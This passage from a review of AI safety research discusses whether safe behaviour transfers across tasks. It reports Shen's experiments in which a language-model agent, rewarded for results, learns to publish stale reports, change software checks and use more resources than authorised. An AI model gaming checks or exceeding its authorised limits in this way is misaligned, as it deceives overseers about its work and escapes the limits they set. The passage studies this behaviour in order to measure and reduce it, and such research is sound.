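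The theory and experiments also cover only some ways of learning to be safe. All the students learned by imitation, whereas most agents in safe exploration learn from the results of their own actions. The theorem covers disturbances but not forbidden regions, where the only evidence is experimental. The theorem applies to a single rule that maps each task to a complete controller. An instinct network or safe guide instead keeps the safety component separate from the task policy, so that component may not have to learn a different safe response for every goal.

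Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for descriptions of tasks and dangers that simplify the relationship between the two. The evidence supports treating the transfer of safe behaviour as a separate problem with its own tests. It does not show that the problem is unsolvable, and an agent that learns by trial and error might do better.

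### Rewards that favour breaking the rules

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested transfer in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent, the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B, used tools to work through simulated office and software tasks. Shen built the tasks so that the agent could always complete them within the rules but could earn more reward by breaking the rules.

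In the Validation task, the agent repairs software and publishes a report on whether the software passes its checks. The reward depends on the report, so the agent can raise its score by publishing an old report or changing the checks. In the Allocation task, the agent distributes resources over several periods. It can use more than it is authorised to, and doing so gets more work done.

Shen trained two versions of the agent on Validation alone. The first received only the task reward. The second received

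$$R_{\text{task}}-\lambda I$$

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the attempt and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. Suppose the best attempt within the rules earns 0.70 and the best attempt outside them earns 0.95. With the penalty, the second falls to −0.05, so following the rules pays better. Any λ above the difference of 0.25 would reverse the order. This is the simple fixed penalty whose size is often hard to choose, but here the designer can calculate how large it has to be.

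The penalty is the same for one small violation as for ten large ones. An agent that has already broken a rule therefore faces no further penalty in that attempt, and it gets the most reward by continuing to break rules. Penalising every unsafe step would avoid this problem.

### From software repair to resource allocation

On Validation, the agent trained on task reward alone broke the rules in all 48 attempts, and the agent trained with the penalty never did. Shen then tested both on Allocation, which neither had trained on. The table gives results for 62 attempts per agent on newly generated cases, and includes the model before either kind of training. A profitable violation is one that earned more than any attempt within the rules could have.

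| Outcome on Allocation | Original model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 20 (32.3%) | 28 (45.2%) | 17 (27.4%) |
| Violations of any kind | 39 (62.9%) | 46 (74.2%) | 39 (62.9%) |

The rate of profitable violations was 27.4% for the agent trained with the penalty and 45.2% for the one trained without it, but the two were trained separately, so the difference doesn't measure how safety training changed a single agent. Compared with the original model, the agent trained with the penalty had only three fewer profitable violations, which could easily be chance, and the same number of violations overall. An agent that never broke the rules on its own task broke them in almost two thirds of its attempts on another task.

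The trained agents seem to differ mostly because the penalty prevented training from making the model less safe. In a separate evaluation, the original model broke the Validation rules in only one of 48 attempts, so there was little rule-breaking for the penalty to remove. Training on task reward alone taught the model to break them every time, and some of that tendency carried over to Allocation. Training with the penalty avoided this but made the model little more cautious than it was originally.

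The penalty did not make the agent too cautious to complete its work. When Shen raised the authorised limit on Allocation to allow more resource use, the agent trained with the penalty scored 0.646 for completed work, compared with 0.572 for the agent trained on task reward alone and 0.632 for the original model.

### Requirements that change during the task

Transfer was stronger in the other direction, from tasks about resources to tasks about evidence. Shen trained another pair of agents on Allocation and on a task with a limited number of calls to an external service. In the test, the agents had to process some data and release a result with a valid report and approval. Partway through, the owner changed the validation rule or replaced the approval, so previously valid documents became invalid. In some versions, permission to use an outside vendor also changed.

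The table shows how often each agent finished the whole task without breaking a rule.

| New task | Original model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Changing evidence and permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Warehouse version | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| Financial version | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Manufacturing version | 58% | 35% | 83% |
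| Public-services version | 27% | 33% | 46% |

Here the agent trained with the penalty did better than the original model on every task, so it had learned something about following rules that applied beyond its training tasks. But in the first two rows, where all three agents did all of the work in every attempt, even the best one broke a rule in 11% of attempts on the first task and 44% on the second. This fits the view that safety carries over less well than skill, although the work was evidently easy for the original model too.

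One likely reason for the better transfer in Shen's experiments is that the instructions for each new task stated the rules. The agent only had to remember them and follow them when breaking them would be to its advantage. The student that copied GPT-5.2 in Slutzky and colleagues' experiment had a harder task, because only its teacher's instructions contained the safety rules. The student had to work out from examples when a warning was needed. A robot in a new building is often in a similar position, because nobody has given it a list of everything that could go wrong.

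The two studies also used different models, tasks and training methods, so comparing them cannot show how much the stated rules helped. A direct test would be to train the same student with and without the rules in its instructions and count violations on new tasks as well as differences from the teacher.
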